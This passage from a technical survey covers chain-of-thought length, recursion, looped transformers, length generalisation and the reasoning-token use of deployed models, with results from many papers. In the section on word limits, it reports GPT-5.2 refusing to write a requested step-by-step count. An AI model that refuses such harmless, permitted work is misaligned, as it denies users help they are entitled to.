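The other half of the search fails in the same way, on rules 1 and 3, so the puzzle has no solution. The search uses seven contexts, but no more than three exist at once, and the model attends to only one of them. With 20 yes-or-no decisions, a full search uses about 2.1 million contexts, of which at most 21 exist at once. The contexts stay short, but their number doubles with every additional decision.

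Two copies of the model could explore the two halves of the tree at the same time. With enough copies, the number of serial steps would grow only with the tree's depth, but the number of copies needed would grow exponentially.

### What each design can reach with a given context

Yang and colleagues compare the designs by fixing the active context at about S tokens, where S is at least n, and putting no limit on the total number of tokens.

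| Design | Problems within reach | If S can be any polynomial in n |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain | all that take time S, none that take much more than S² | P |
| Summarising, as in PENCIL | those that need memory S | PSPACE |
| Deep recursion | those that take time exponential in S | EXPTIME |

The limit on summarising applies to every design that keeps a single context. A computer can simulate such a design while storing only the current text, so the design cannot solve problems that need much more memory than that text takes up. Recursion to a fixed depth has the same limit, because it adds only a fixed number of waiting contexts.

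Deep recursion goes further because no context has to hold the whole state of the computation. In one version of the proof, each context contains the input and a short question, such as "What was in cell p after step t?" To answer it, the model calls itself to find where the machine's head was one step earlier. If the head was on a different cell, cell p has not changed, and the model finds what it held after step t − 1. If the head was on cell p, the model finds the machine's state and the symbol it was reading, then looks up in the machine's rules which symbol it wrote. The step numbers have only about 100 binary digits even for a run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

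This saving in context can require many more calls. The questions overlap, and the basic model recomputes an answer every time it needs it. The number of calls can grow like 4ᵀ for a run of T steps, which is about a trillion calls for 20 steps. For problems that take time exponential in S, the total number of tokens is then doubly exponential. Software can avoid the repetition by storing every answer, which brings the total back to a single exponential, but it may have to store exponentially many answers. The number of waiting contexts can also grow in proportion to T.

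Yang and colleagues describe deep recursion as strictly stronger than summarising. With polynomial contexts, this is true only if EXPTIME is larger than PSPACE, which is unproven. Deep recursion is certainly stronger than an ordinary chain, because EXPTIME is known to be larger than P.

None of this removes the need for exponentially many tokens. If the active context never exceeds S tokens, a Turing machine can compute each token from scratch in about S² steps. A problem that takes 2ⁿ steps therefore needs at least about 2ⁿ / S² tokens. For n = 100 and a context of 10,000 tokens, this bound is about 10²² tokens, compared with about 10¹⁵ for an ordinary chain. It is higher because a token in a short context draws on much less text than a late token in an enormous chain.

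### Experiments with recursive models

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, on recursive search traces for SAT puzzles written in ordinary language. The training puzzles had up to 30 clauses and up to 15 variables. The test used 100 new puzzles at each of three levels:

| Level | Clauses | Recursive model | Qwen3-235B | GPT-4o |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
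| Easy | 4–19 | 98% | 88.0% | 69.9% |
| Medium | 20–30 | 95% | 64.8% | 55.2% |
| Hard | 31–50 | 64% | 51.4% | 48.8% |

Guessing would give 50%. The recursive model scored higher than that on hard puzzles without being trained on any, although with 100 puzzles the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. The comparison gives little evidence about recursion itself, because the recursive model was trained on a suitable algorithm, while the other models, from 2024 and 2025, were only prompted. Nobody fine-tuned the same model to write the search as one ordinary chain.

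The second experiment is a fairer test. Three copies of a small transformer, each with 3.2 million parameters, learned from the same proofs of which player can force a win in Go positions on a 4 × 4 board. One wrote ordinary chains, one deleted finished work as in PENCIL, and one used calls and returns.

| Measure | Ordinary chain | PENCIL | Recursive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fully correct traces, positions like those in training | 73.4% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
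| Fully correct traces, longer searches | 1.0% | 5.6% | 38.5% |
| Longest active context, in tokens | 16,356 | 595 | 54 |

The second row shows models trained on the positions with the shortest searches and tested on those with the longest. In this test, the recursive traces averaged 9,876 tokens and the ordinary chains averaged 6,956. Recursion therefore increased the total length but kept each context much shorter. The average context had about 29 tokens in training and 31 in the test, so longer searches mostly used more contexts of about the same size.

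The researchers measured these percentages by giving the model the correct text before each token, and they counted a trace as correct only if the model predicted every token. The percentages therefore don't show how often a model can carry out a search by itself. The researchers also let the models generate whole traces by themselves, but only on positions like those in training. In these runs, the recursive model produced a valid proof with the right answer 96.9% of the time, compared with 81.6% for the ordinary chain and 90.6% for PENCIL. The ordinary chain gave the right winner 96.9% of the time, so some of its right answers came from invalid proofs.

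### One long chain or many short ones

A system can also run many independent chains and combine their answers by voting. With k chains of t tokens each, the total is k × t tokens, but the active context and the number of serial steps are those of a single chain. SAT suits this in principle because each chain can test one combination of values, though covering every combination for n variables may take 2ⁿ chains.

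For other problems, splitting the work in this way barely helps. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which a network has two separate parts and the question is which of two points is connected to a given starting point. One chain of polynomial length can solve this by searching the network. But a majority vote over polynomially many chains of fixed length does hardly better than guessing on large networks, because each chain stays within TC0 and the vote adds only one majority gate. The proof assumes that some problem solvable with logarithmic memory lies outside TC0.

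The exponential gap in the paper's subtitle, where a long chain is "worth exponentially many short ones", comes from a different argument. Suppose a route has d sections, and each section offers a short path of l links and a long path of 2l links that look the same at the start. A searcher who picks at random travels 1.5 × l × d links on average. A single search allowed somewhat more than 2 × l × d links almost always reaches the end. If the limit is 20% below the average, the search's advantage over guessing is at most about 0.25 percentage points for 200 sections and 0.0006 percentage points for 400. The number of these short searches needed to match the long one therefore grows exponentially with d, while the length of the long search grows only in proportion to d.

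Mirtaheri and colleagues proved this for an idealised searcher that can only look up the neighbours of points it has already found. They acknowledge that nobody has proved that transformers have the same limitation, but their experiments support the comparison. They trained small transformers on five-section networks with dead ends. Models trained to write out a full search, including its wrong turns, always found a valid route, while those trained to write only the shortest route never did, because they could not identify the short path in advance. A random walk would find the shortest route about once in 768 attempts.

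Three open-weight reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters each showed a similar pattern on a smaller network. They needed chains of roughly a thousand tokens to do better than guessing, and voting helped only beyond that length. Mirtaheri and colleagues also found that once the chains were long enough, adding more chains could be a better use of tokens than lengthening them.

### Working without writing

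A model can compute intermediate results without turning each one into a token. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times on its internal lists of numbers before it produces any output. In a related design called Coconut, the final list of numbers becomes the next input in place of a token. Researchers call this latent thought.

Loops can do many things at once, so in the puzzle of the five cups they can use the faster method of combining instructions in pairs. The class TCᵏ is like TC0 except that the depth of the circuit may grow like (log n)ᵏ. Xu and Sato (2026) proved in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* that latent thought with about (log n)ᵏ iterations solves exactly the problems in TCᵏ, while a chain with about (log n)ᵏ tokens stays within TCᵏ⁻¹. If these classes differ, which is unproven, loops are more powerful than chains with the same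 number of steps. The proof allows a different model for each input length, with internal lists that grow polynomially.

In their experiments on a task like the cups puzzle with 64 instructions, a looped model's accuracy rose from 0.8% with four loops to 100% with six, which is also the number of rounds needed to combine 64 instructions in pairs. Models with chains scored 0.8% with 16 tokens and 100% with 32. On arithmetic expressions, four loops gave 99.4%, compared with 82.5% for 64 tokens. Each loop recomputes every position in the text, while each chain step computes only one, so loops reduce the number of serial steps but not necessarily the total computation.

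Xu and Sato also found an advantage for chains. Because the software can choose its tokens at random, a chain can run random trials to estimate how many solutions a problem has. The hidden steps in their model of latent thought involve no randomness. If some counting problems can be approximated efficiently only with randomness, polynomially long chains can solve problems that polynomially many loops cannot. This advantage comes from the random choices rather than from writing out the steps.

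Memory also limits loops. Zhang (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers*, considers loops that carry only a small internal state from one iteration to the next. A computer can simulate such a loop by storing that state and rereading the input as needed, so more iterations add time but almost no memory. If the state grows only like a power of log n, these loops cannot solve the hardest problems in P, such as evaluating logic circuits, unless every problem in P can be solved with very little memory. A polynomially long chain can solve them because its text serves as growing memory. Zhang's result doesn't apply to standard looped transformers, which keep a list of numbers for every position in the input.

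Chains and loops can also work together. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, describe a transformer that simulates a Turing machine and runs L loops for each token it writes. It needs only 1/L of the tokens and 1/L of the active context that the same simulation needs without loops. However, the theorem allows L to grow only as fast as the overhead of the simulation without loops. At best, the loops remove that overhead, and the model still writes about one token for each step of the Turing machine. The construction also assumes that the input is already in the model's memory in a special arrangement, and Zhou and Lu don't count the work of putting it there.

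Their work shows that the length of the visible chain need not reflect the amount of serial computation. But problems that take exponential time still need exponentially many loops or an exponentially large internal state, because polynomially many loops over a text of polynomial length take only polynomial time.

### Meaningless tokens

Earlier experiments found no benefit from rows of dots, but some tasks do benefit. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) uses a task where the model must decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero when each digit is added separately and carries are dropped. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three do. A model can use one dot for each pair of numbers. In one layer, each dot adds its pair, and in the next it checks whether some other number completes the sum. The dots work in parallel, so the final position only has to check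 whether any of them succeeded.

Small models with 34 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on this task with dots but failed without them, even after five times as much training. But the models learned to use dots only when training also included written chains that broke the problem into independent pairs. They did not learn this from chains in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as in most human reasoning.

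Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, showed that a transformer of fixed depth with polynomially many such tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. The tokens let the model consider many combinations at once. For a question about three positions in a text of length n, n³ tokens give each combination its own token. If the model also loops about (log n)ᵈ times, it can solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ.

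Filler therefore increases the active context but adds no serial steps. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) describes the result as wider parallel computation that is strictly less expressive than a chain. For transformers whose precision grows with log n, this gap depends on TC0 being smaller than P. Exponentially many filler dots could in principle test every combination of values for a SAT formula's variables at once, but the text would then be as long as the chain it was meant to replace.

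### Handing the work to a program

An external program can reduce the number of tokens more than any of these designs can. To solve a SAT problem, a model can write the formula in the format of a standard solver, run the solver and read the answer. The model writes about as many tokens as the formula is long, keeps a small active context and takes few serial steps itself, even if the solver searches for hours on a different machine.

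Yang and colleagues likewise do not count the work inside a tool when they extend their analysis of recursive models to systems in which ordinary software coordinates several models and tools. If each tool works within time exponential in S and memory proportional to S, no such system can solve more problems than the simple model with calls and returns. A more powerful tool would let the system solve more problems, but the additional power would come from the tool.

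Moving the work to a processor can still make a large practical difference, because a processor carries out a simple step far faster than a language model writes a token. The 2⁴⁰ steps that would take a language model about 350 years take 18 minutes on a processor that carries out a billion steps a second. But at n = 63 the processor needs about 290 years. A ten-million-fold speedup raises the largest practical n by only about 23.

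Programs help most when a long output follows a simple rule or when a solver can exploit the structure of a particular problem. For example, a short program can print all the moves for the Tower of Hanoi. But programs can't make the worst cases of n × n chess tractable, because those cases take exponential time on any computer.

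## Whether models learn to run chains longer than those in training

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce errors on examples. It may never reach the weights constructed by hand in proofs about what chains can compute.

Training can only use chains that fit within the available memory and computing time, and a chain that grows exponentially with the size of the question soon exceeds those limits. To solve larger cases, the model has to continue correctly beyond the longest chain in its training, which researchers call length generalisation.

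### Why parity is hard to learn without a chain

With the right weights, a model can compute parity even without a chain of thought, but training rarely produces those weights when inputs are long. In 2024 Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin explained this in terms of sensitivity. The average sensitivity of a yes-or-no problem is the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped, averaged over all inputs. For 100-bit inputs, it is 100 for parity, about 8 for majority, and almost 0 for checking whether all bits are 1.

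Hahn and Rofin proved that if a problem's sensitivity grows in proportion to input length, a transformer can represent the problem only at a sharp minimum, a setting of the weights that works but where a slight change sharply increases the error. Training moves the weights in fairly coarse steps, so it tends to miss such settings and settle where the error changes more gradually.

A chain with one state per bit avoids the problem, because each token depends only on the previous state and one new bit. Amiri and colleagues tested how many of these states a model can skip. They trained two-layer transformers on random strings of up to 500 bits, with chains that gave the parity after every k-th bit. The models succeeded for k up to about 3, or about 167 tokens for 500 bits, and failed with sparser chains. Chains of dots helped much less than chains of states, even with far more dots than bits.

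These runs trained and tested each model at one input length and one chain length, so they did not test length generalisation. The results show that training can find weights for a linear chain on 500 bits, but not that a model trained on 30 bits could handle 500.

### Supervising each step

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses a different measure of difficulty, the globality degree. This is the smallest number of input tokens that a model must look at together to learn anything useful about the answer, if it already knows how often each token occurs. For the parity of k particular bits out of n, where k is at most half of n, the globality degree is k, because any k − 1 of those bits give no information about the answer. Globality doesn't explain why the parity of the whole input is difficult, since the number of 1s determines the answer. That difficulty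 is explained by sensitivity.

The main example is a network of 2n points that forms either one ring or two separate rings of n points each. The model must decide whether two marked points are connected. Any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so the globality is at least n. Without a chain of thought, a model with 10 million parameters learned small versions but failed from n = 7 onwards, even after 100,000 training steps.

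Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing only if the globality stays constant as the input grows. They prove that, under certain technical assumptions, training fails on a variant with one or three rings. The proof also covers models that are allowed to write a chain of polynomial length but get feedback only on the final answer, so room for intermediate steps is not enough if nothing in the training indicates what the steps should be.

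If training supervises every step by including the running parity in the examples, each token depends on only two earlier tokens, so the globality falls from k to 2. A chain that follows the ring from point to point has a globality of 3, and models learned it easily. Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved a related result for one-layer transformers in 2024. Gradient-based training takes a very large number of updates to learn the parity of an unknown set of bits without supervised steps, but a single update can be enough when training supplies the correct intermediate parities.

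The negative results apply to models that start from random weights. DeepSeek-R1 also learned from rewards for its final answers, but it started from a model that had already been trained on a great deal of worked reasoning, so these results do not rule out its success.

### How many examples a long chain takes

Supervised steps make learning possible, and longer chains turn out to need few additional examples. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, consider a model with L layers and W parameters, inputs of n tokens and chains of t tokens. To give wrong answers at most a fraction ε of the time, it needs about

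L × W × log((n + t) × W) / ε

training examples, ignoring constants and a further factor of log(1/ε). The learning rule is simply to choose weights that reproduce every token of every training chain. Yang and colleagues also proved a nearly matching lower bound for all learning rules, so no cleverer use of the chains would save much.

Because t appears only inside a logarithm, it has little effect. For a model with 25 million parameters, lengthening the input and chain together from 1,000 tokens to a million raises the formula's value by only 29%.

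*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) removes even this logarithm for a vocabulary of two tokens, when the result is stated in terms of VC dimension, a standard measure of a model class's flexibility. The method trains several models on random resamples of the examples and chooses each token by majority vote. For most questions, most of the models are right at every step, although different models may be wrong at different steps. Twenty-eight models are enough for chains of a million tokens and 99% confidence in the result. Some classes do require a factor of log t if the method instead uses a single model that fits all the training chains. The two papers' results are consistent because the VC dimension of a transformer itself grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

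### A limit on generalising to longer chains

Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, reached a far more pessimistic result about chains longer than those in training. They study an idealised learner that is trained on every correct chain up to some length. The learner selects the simplest transformer that reproduces all of these chains, from among those with fixed-precision arithmetic whose use of position depends on short distances between tokens. They ask whether this transformer also gets much longer chains right once the training chains are long enough.

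Kraus and colleagues proved that, with a finite vocabulary and standard position encodings, an idealised learner can in general learn to run chains longer than those in training only for problems in TC0. A transformer without a chain is already limited to these problems. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, the idealised learner fails on the puzzle of the five cups.

The proof uses C-RASP, a small programming language that describes what transformers can compute by counting. A C-RASP program can count how many earlier tokens meet some condition and compare the counts. Apart from the last few tokens of the input, the chain depends on the input only through a fixed number of these counts. Three counts over an input of 1,000 tokens have about a billion possible combinations, and in general the number of combinations is polynomial in the input length. Everything the model writes afterwards depends only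 on which combination occurred, so a TC0 circuit can compute the counts and look up the final answer in a table without producing the chain.

This argument does not depend on the length of the chain, so under these assumptions even an exponentially long chain would not let a model solve problems outside TC0.

Under the theorem, the learner fails on problems outside TC0 at some rate of growth in the test length. This still allows modest extrapolation, so a model trained on 30 steps may manage 60, as long as it cannot handle arbitrary lengths.

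To test how well this theory predicts real training, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small transformers without chains of thought on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. C-RASP correctly predicted 13 of 16 outcomes, more than any of the six other theories they compared. But it wrongly ruled out a task that requires finding an earlier occurrence of a token and copying what followed it, because it has no operation for looking something up by its content. It correctly predicted failure on parity, but the models could not even fit their training data, which suggests a problem with training itself. The missing lookup operation is less of a problem for Kraus and colleagues' limit, because they also proved it directly for the more general class of transformers behind the idealised learner.

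### Why the two results do not conflict

Longer chains need hardly any extra examples, yet a model cannot learn to continue them, because the two results concern different tests. Yang and colleagues' learner gets relatively few examples, but each contains a complete chain of the same length as those in the test. Kraus and colleagues' learner gets every possible example up to a certain length but is tested on longer ones. A statistical guarantee covers new questions from the same source as the training questions, and longer questions come from a different source.

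This matters most for exponentially long chains. For a model with 25 million parameters, the formula for the number of training examples gives a value only about 3.6 times as large for chains of 2¹⁰⁰ tokens as for chains of 1,000. But each example would be 2¹⁰⁰ tokens long, so nobody could produce the training data. The model must therefore generalise from shorter chains, unless the software keeps its context short.

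The sample-complexity bounds also don't account for the computation needed to find the weights, which sensitivity and globality make harder. Yang and colleagues assume hard attention. For softmax attention, the best upper bound they know of grows polynomially with the length of the text.

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) covers the two kinds of generalisation in one theory, where the length of the training strings trades off against the amount of data. According to its subtitle, a few long strings can be better than many short ones.

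### Signposts and logged changes

Kraus and colleagues identify two operations that prevent a chain from generalising to greater lengths. The first is copying, or more generally finding one's place in a long text. Suppose a model follows a list of swaps for the five cups. There are only ten different swaps, so a long list contains many repeated passages, and the model cannot tell from the surrounding text which copy it has reached. An exact position number would identify the copy, but the idealised learner cannot learn a rule for using such numbers at arbitrary distances.

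The second is finding the last write to a tape cell. All the entries for a cell match its name equally well, and the penalty Merrill and Sabharwal use to break such ties requires more precise arithmetic as the text grows.

To solve the first problem, Kraus and colleagues give each cell its own token, a signpost, and put the signposts into the input next to the symbols. To move one cell to the right, the model writes the next signpost in the sequence. For the second problem, the chain records changes instead of values. An entry says that a cell went from A to B, and the model finds the current symbol by counting. Suppose a cell starts with A and the log for it reads A to B, B to A, A to C:

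| Symbol | At the start | Changes to it | Changes from it | Balance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The current symbol is always the only one with a balance of 1. The order of the entries no longer matters, so the model never has to find the latest entry.

With unlimited signposts, the idealised learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine to any length. For a machine with one tape, the chain has four tokens per step, plus the tokens for the output. This is a large improvement on Jiang and colleagues' earlier construction, which also generalises to greater lengths but can need exponentially long chains.

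A real model has a finite vocabulary, but its context window is also finite, and Kraus and colleagues note that it would need at most half as many signposts as the window has tokens. The number needed depends on how many tape cells the computation uses, not on how long it runs, so a search that takes 2ⁿ steps but reuses a small part of the tape needs few signposts. The model must have seen every signpost in training, so each training example starts its numbering at a random point.

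### Training runs with the new formats

Kraus and colleagues tested these ideas on transformers with 25 million parameters. They trained the models on problems of up to 30 steps or symbols and tested them on problems of up to 60.

For parity, the usual chain gives the state after every bit, so the input 0010100 produces "even, even, odd, odd, even, even, even". The new format writes a state only when it changes, so the same input produces "even, odd, even". The model can write this chain without tracking its position in the input, because the chain is complete when it has one more token than the input has 1s. Models using the usual format failed on longer inputs, while those using the new one still worked at twice the training length.

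Signposts clearly improved accuracy on longer logical formulas. In the cups puzzle, where each instruction swaps two of five objects, signposts let the models generalize to about 1.7 times the training length, and logging the changes as well improved the results further. The reason became clear in a version with only two kinds of object, where the same objects recur often in the chains and make the right entry harder to find. Signposts greatly reduced copying errors there, but the models made more mistakes updating the state as inputs grew longer. Logging the changes removed most of those mistakes.

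The gains are real but small compared with exponential growth, and they were not easy to get. The researchers tried seven random seeds with three settings for each format and reported the best three runs, chosen partly by performance on longer inputs. When they trained on up to 50 swaps, only one run with both improvements generalised to longer lists. The researchers suspect these models needed more training.

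They also tried the formats as prompts for three open-weight models with 7, 24 and 70 billion parameters, using ordinary numbers as signposts. With five worked examples in the prompt, signposts generally raised accuracy on formulas and swaps, especially on longer problems. Without signposts, the models sometimes scored worse than guessing because they stopped following the instructions.

The formula test is hard to interpret because the signposts solve part of the problem for the model. They number the parts of the formula in the order of evaluation and list the numbers of the parts that each operator combines, so the model no longer has to work out how the brackets nest. In another test, the models read a short program that repeatedly changed its variables and had to give the final values without a chain. They did much better when comments in the program showed each variable's old and new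 value. This supports the idea that the format matters, but writing the comments required someone to track the values first. Kraus and colleagues acknowledge that for ordinary questions, it may not be clear what the cells and their changes would be.

### Repeating a step of fixed size

Software can also avoid the problem by deleting old steps, so that the text never grows much longer than in training. Abbe and colleagues compared this method with an ordinary supervised chain on their ring puzzle. The chains took 6 steps in training and 12 in the test. The ordinary model was soon perfect on 6 steps but failed on 12. Every input network had 24 points, so the number of steps alone caused the failure.

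In their alternative, the inductive scratchpad, the model attends only to the question and the latest state, and the software renumbers the positions as if that state were the first. Each step then looks like every other step, and the model succeeded on 12. For parity, a model trained on up to 30 bits generalized to 50 or 55, depending on the random seed. For addition, one version generalized from 10 digits to 18, and another, with a less natural input format, from 4 to 26. The question still grows in these two tasks, which may be why the gains are limited.

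For Sudoku, Brösamle and Eckstein used a related method in which the model regularly summarises its search and continues from the summary. The segments between summaries had similar lengths in training and testing, while the total reasoning length varied by orders of magnitude. They call this constant-space generalisation and consider it significantly simpler than length generalisation. The method suits searches that run for a long time but need little memory. If the search state grows with the problem, the model again has to handle texts longer than any it trained on.

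## How many reasoning tokens deployed models use

The experiments on length generalisation mostly used small transformers that researchers trained themselves. Commercial models are trained on far more data, and companies rarely disclose what it contains, so it is hard to apply theories about training to these models. But anyone with access to one can give it problems of increasing size and count the tokens it uses.

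Tomlinson and colleagues did this for majority, triplet matching and reachability, the three problems for which they had proved linear lower bounds in their simplified model. The lists had 5, 11, 25, 51, 75 or 101 items. The networks for reachability had the same numbers of points, and up to three times as many one-way streets as points. At each size, each model got 250 instances whose answer was "yes" and 250 whose answer was "no".

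The answers were hard to guess. Each list of 101 bits had 51 of one kind and 50 of the other, so miscounting a single bit could change the answer. When the right answer for a network was "no", the network had two halves with no street between them, and the start and the destination were in different halves.

### Token use with reasoning on and off

GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, lets users switch its hidden reasoning off or set it to low, medium or high effort. With reasoning off, its accuracy soon fell to chance as the problems grew. At every other setting, it was nearly perfect on all three problems, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly linearly with n.

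Tomlinson and colleagues also tested whether the model simply writes more when a question is longer, using problems that are easy according to their theory, such as finding the largest number in a list. Accuracy on these problems was near perfect even without reasoning, and with reasoning on, the model didn't use more tokens for longer lists. The growth therefore depends on the kind of problem as well as the length of the question.

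Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used far more tokens. At n = 101, it wrote 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on majority and on triplet matching, or 80 to 90 per list item. Its accuracy on majority still dropped to about 75% for the longer lists. The theorem for majority gives a lower bound of only about six tokens at n = 101, even for a model with a one-bit summary and one attended token. Gemini's token use is consistent with that bound but far too high to test it.

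### Limits of 50, 100 and 200 words

Users can't precisely control the length of hidden reasoning, so Tomlinson and colleagues switched it off and had GPT-5.2 write out its reasoning in the visible answer. In different prompts, they asked it simply to think step by step, to follow an algorithm they described, or to write exactly 50, 100 or 200 words.

On triplet matching and reachability, 50 or 100 words of working gave better results than none, but accuracy still fell as the problems grew. With 200 words, accuracy was nearly perfect even at n = 101, which suggests that the hidden reasoning is longer than it needs to be. Accuracy also stayed high without a word limit, and the length of the working again grew about linearly.

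GPT-5.2 did badly on majority for a different reason. It often gave a total without counting, or refused to count step by step even though the prompt asked for it. One reply began "I can't provide the requested step-by-step chain-of-thought counting" and then gave the correct totals for 25 bits. In another, the model wrote a running count bit by bit and got the right answer, so it could follow the method. Tomlinson and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's training or prompting discourages the model from disclosing its reasoning. The low majority scores with written working are therefore weak evidence of how many tokens the problem requires.

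### Enough tokens and necessary tokens

If a model solves nearly all instances of a given size with 200 words of reasoning, 200 words are enough for that model at that size. If it fails with 100 words, 100 could still be enough, because a better prompt or different training might shorten its reasoning.

The range of sizes is also too small to establish how token use grows. For example, a straight line that agrees with the exponential function 1.01ⁿ at n = 5 and n = 101 differs from it by only about 10% in between, which would be hard to notice in noisy data. At n = 1,000, the line has reached about 18 and the exponential about 21,000. Majority doesn't need exponentially long chains, because a running count is enough. But for a problem with no known short method, measurements up to n = 101 could look linear even if token use grew exponentially.

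Access limited which models the researchers could test. They left out the Claude models because Anthropic didn't report their reasoning tokens or let users turn reasoning off. They could send Gemini 3 Pro only 250 requests a day, so running the 9,000 instances would have taken 36 days for each setting. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so the GPT-5.2 token counts come from an older model.

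### A minimum for each question

Ordinary benchmarks have no parameter n that researchers can increase, but they can vary the length of the chain for a fixed question. Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, tried 31 prompts on models from 2024 that had no built-in reasoning mode. Here are some of the results for GPT-4o on 500 multiple-choice mathematics questions:

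| Instruction | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Give only the final answer | 42% | 10 |
| Do not use proper grammar | 79% | 189 |
| Use only numbers or equations | 79% | 222 |
| Respond in Chinese | 75% | 326 |
| Be concise | 80% | 415 |
| Think step by step | 81% | 586 |

Ungrammatical notes were almost as accurate as full explanations and took about a third of the tokens. Across all the prompts, accuracy depended mainly on length and much less on style.

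Lee and colleagues explain this with the token complexity hypothesis, under which a model answers a question correctly exactly when its chain has at least τ tokens, where the threshold τ depends on the model and the question. On one competition question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's threshold was about 53 tokens, and the rule held for 29 of the 31 prompts. Averaged over all questions, the best threshold for each question correctly classified 90% to 97% of answers as right or wrong, depending on the model and benchmark.

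These percentages make the hypothesis look stronger than it is. The researchers chose each threshold to fit 31 results and scored it on the same 31. If a model solved a question in 28 of the 31 runs and length made no difference, a threshold below the shortest chain would still classify 90% of the runs correctly. The sharp rise in the table is better evidence, because the same model got nearly twice as many questions right when it wrote some intermediate steps.

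The threshold depends on the model as well as the question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku had almost the same accuracy on GSM8K, but Sonnet's average threshold was 18 tokens and Haiku's was 42. Token complexity in this sense therefore differs from the lower bounds in complexity theory, which apply to every model that meets their assumptions.

Lee and colleagues estimated that if every chain stopped at its threshold, the average length would fall to between 1/11 and 2/5 of what step-by-step prompting produced, with no loss of accuracy. This figure is idealised, partly because it allows no tokens for questions the model never solved. Achieving it would also require knowing the thresholds in advance. When a prompt asked GPT-4o to estimate how many tokens it needed and then use that many, the resulting lengths matched the thresholds no better than the lengths of the ungrammatical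 notes did.

### The length at which accuracy peaks

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *When More is Less* that extra tokens can lower accuracy, which the token complexity hypothesis rules out. They used Qwen2.5 models of four sizes to generate 60 solutions of varying length for each of a set of hard competition questions. Accuracy first rose with the number of steps and then fell. The best number of steps was 14 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 4 for the 72-billion-parameter model. For the smallest model, the best number also tended to be higher on questions that were harder for it.

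The count is in steps rather than tokens, and a large model may put more into each step. Choosing the best length after seeing the results also makes that length look somewhat better than it is. A second experiment avoids both problems because the researchers controlled how much work each step did. They trained small transformers on long sums, with a control token that set how many additions to carry out per step. For sums with 24 additions, one such model had these accuracies:

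| Steps in the chain | 5 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 96% | 95% | 94% | 89% | 68% |

The sums were equally difficult in every column, so the length and layout of the chain caused the decline. Smaller steps are easier, but a chain needs more of them, which creates more chances for a mistake. Deeper models, which can do more in one step, were most accurate with fewer steps. When Wu and colleagues continued the training with reinforcement learning, the model produced the five-step chains more often. DeepSeek-R1's chains grew longer in training, so reinforcement learning can either lengthen or shorten chains.

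Reasoning models follow a similar curve. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that accuracy on the 2024 AIME first rose and then fell as chains got longer for DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. But in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026), the hardest group of AIME problems had no obvious best length, although very long chains could still reduce accuracy.

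### Why longer chains are wrong more often

In most collections of model answers, the wrong answers have longer chains of thought than the correct ones. This could be because hard questions lead to both longer chains and more mistakes, in which case cutting the chains short would not improve accuracy.

*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) rules out this explanation by comparing chains for the same question. The researchers gave ten reasoning models questions in competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and collected 16 chains per question from each model. If a model averages 20,000 characters on a question, a chain of 25,000 counts as 5,000 over, however hard the question is. By this measure, longer chains were still less accurate for most of the models, most clearly on the harder mathematics questions. On easy ones, some DeepSeek models did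 better with longer chains.

Other comparisons of chains for the same question also found that shorter ones were more accurate. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that a model's shortest chain was more accurate than its longest by up to 34.5 percentage points, even though the comparison left out chains that never finished. But when *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) ranked ten chains per question by length, the shortest was the most accurate in only one of four cases. In the other three, accuracy peaked at the second, third or fourth shortest.

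A within-question comparison rules out difficulty as the cause, but length may still be only a symptom. A model that takes a wrong turn early on may write more because it keeps getting stuck. Feng and colleagues therefore edited the chains. They took 240 chains that had ended in a wrong answer, found a line of attack that the model had abandoned, and cut the text off there. The model then continued eight times from each version:

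| Model and abandoned attempt | Left in | Replaced by a short summary | Removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7% | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first | 28.1% | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last | 16.5% | 25.2% | 27.3% |

The percentages are the share of continuations that reached the right answer. Removing the failed attempt helped in every case, so failed attempts harm the reasoning that follows them. Besides saving context, this is a practical reason to delete dead ends, as PENCIL does. In the first gpt-oss row, a short summary of the failed attempt did almost as much damage as the full text, which suggests that content matters as well as length.

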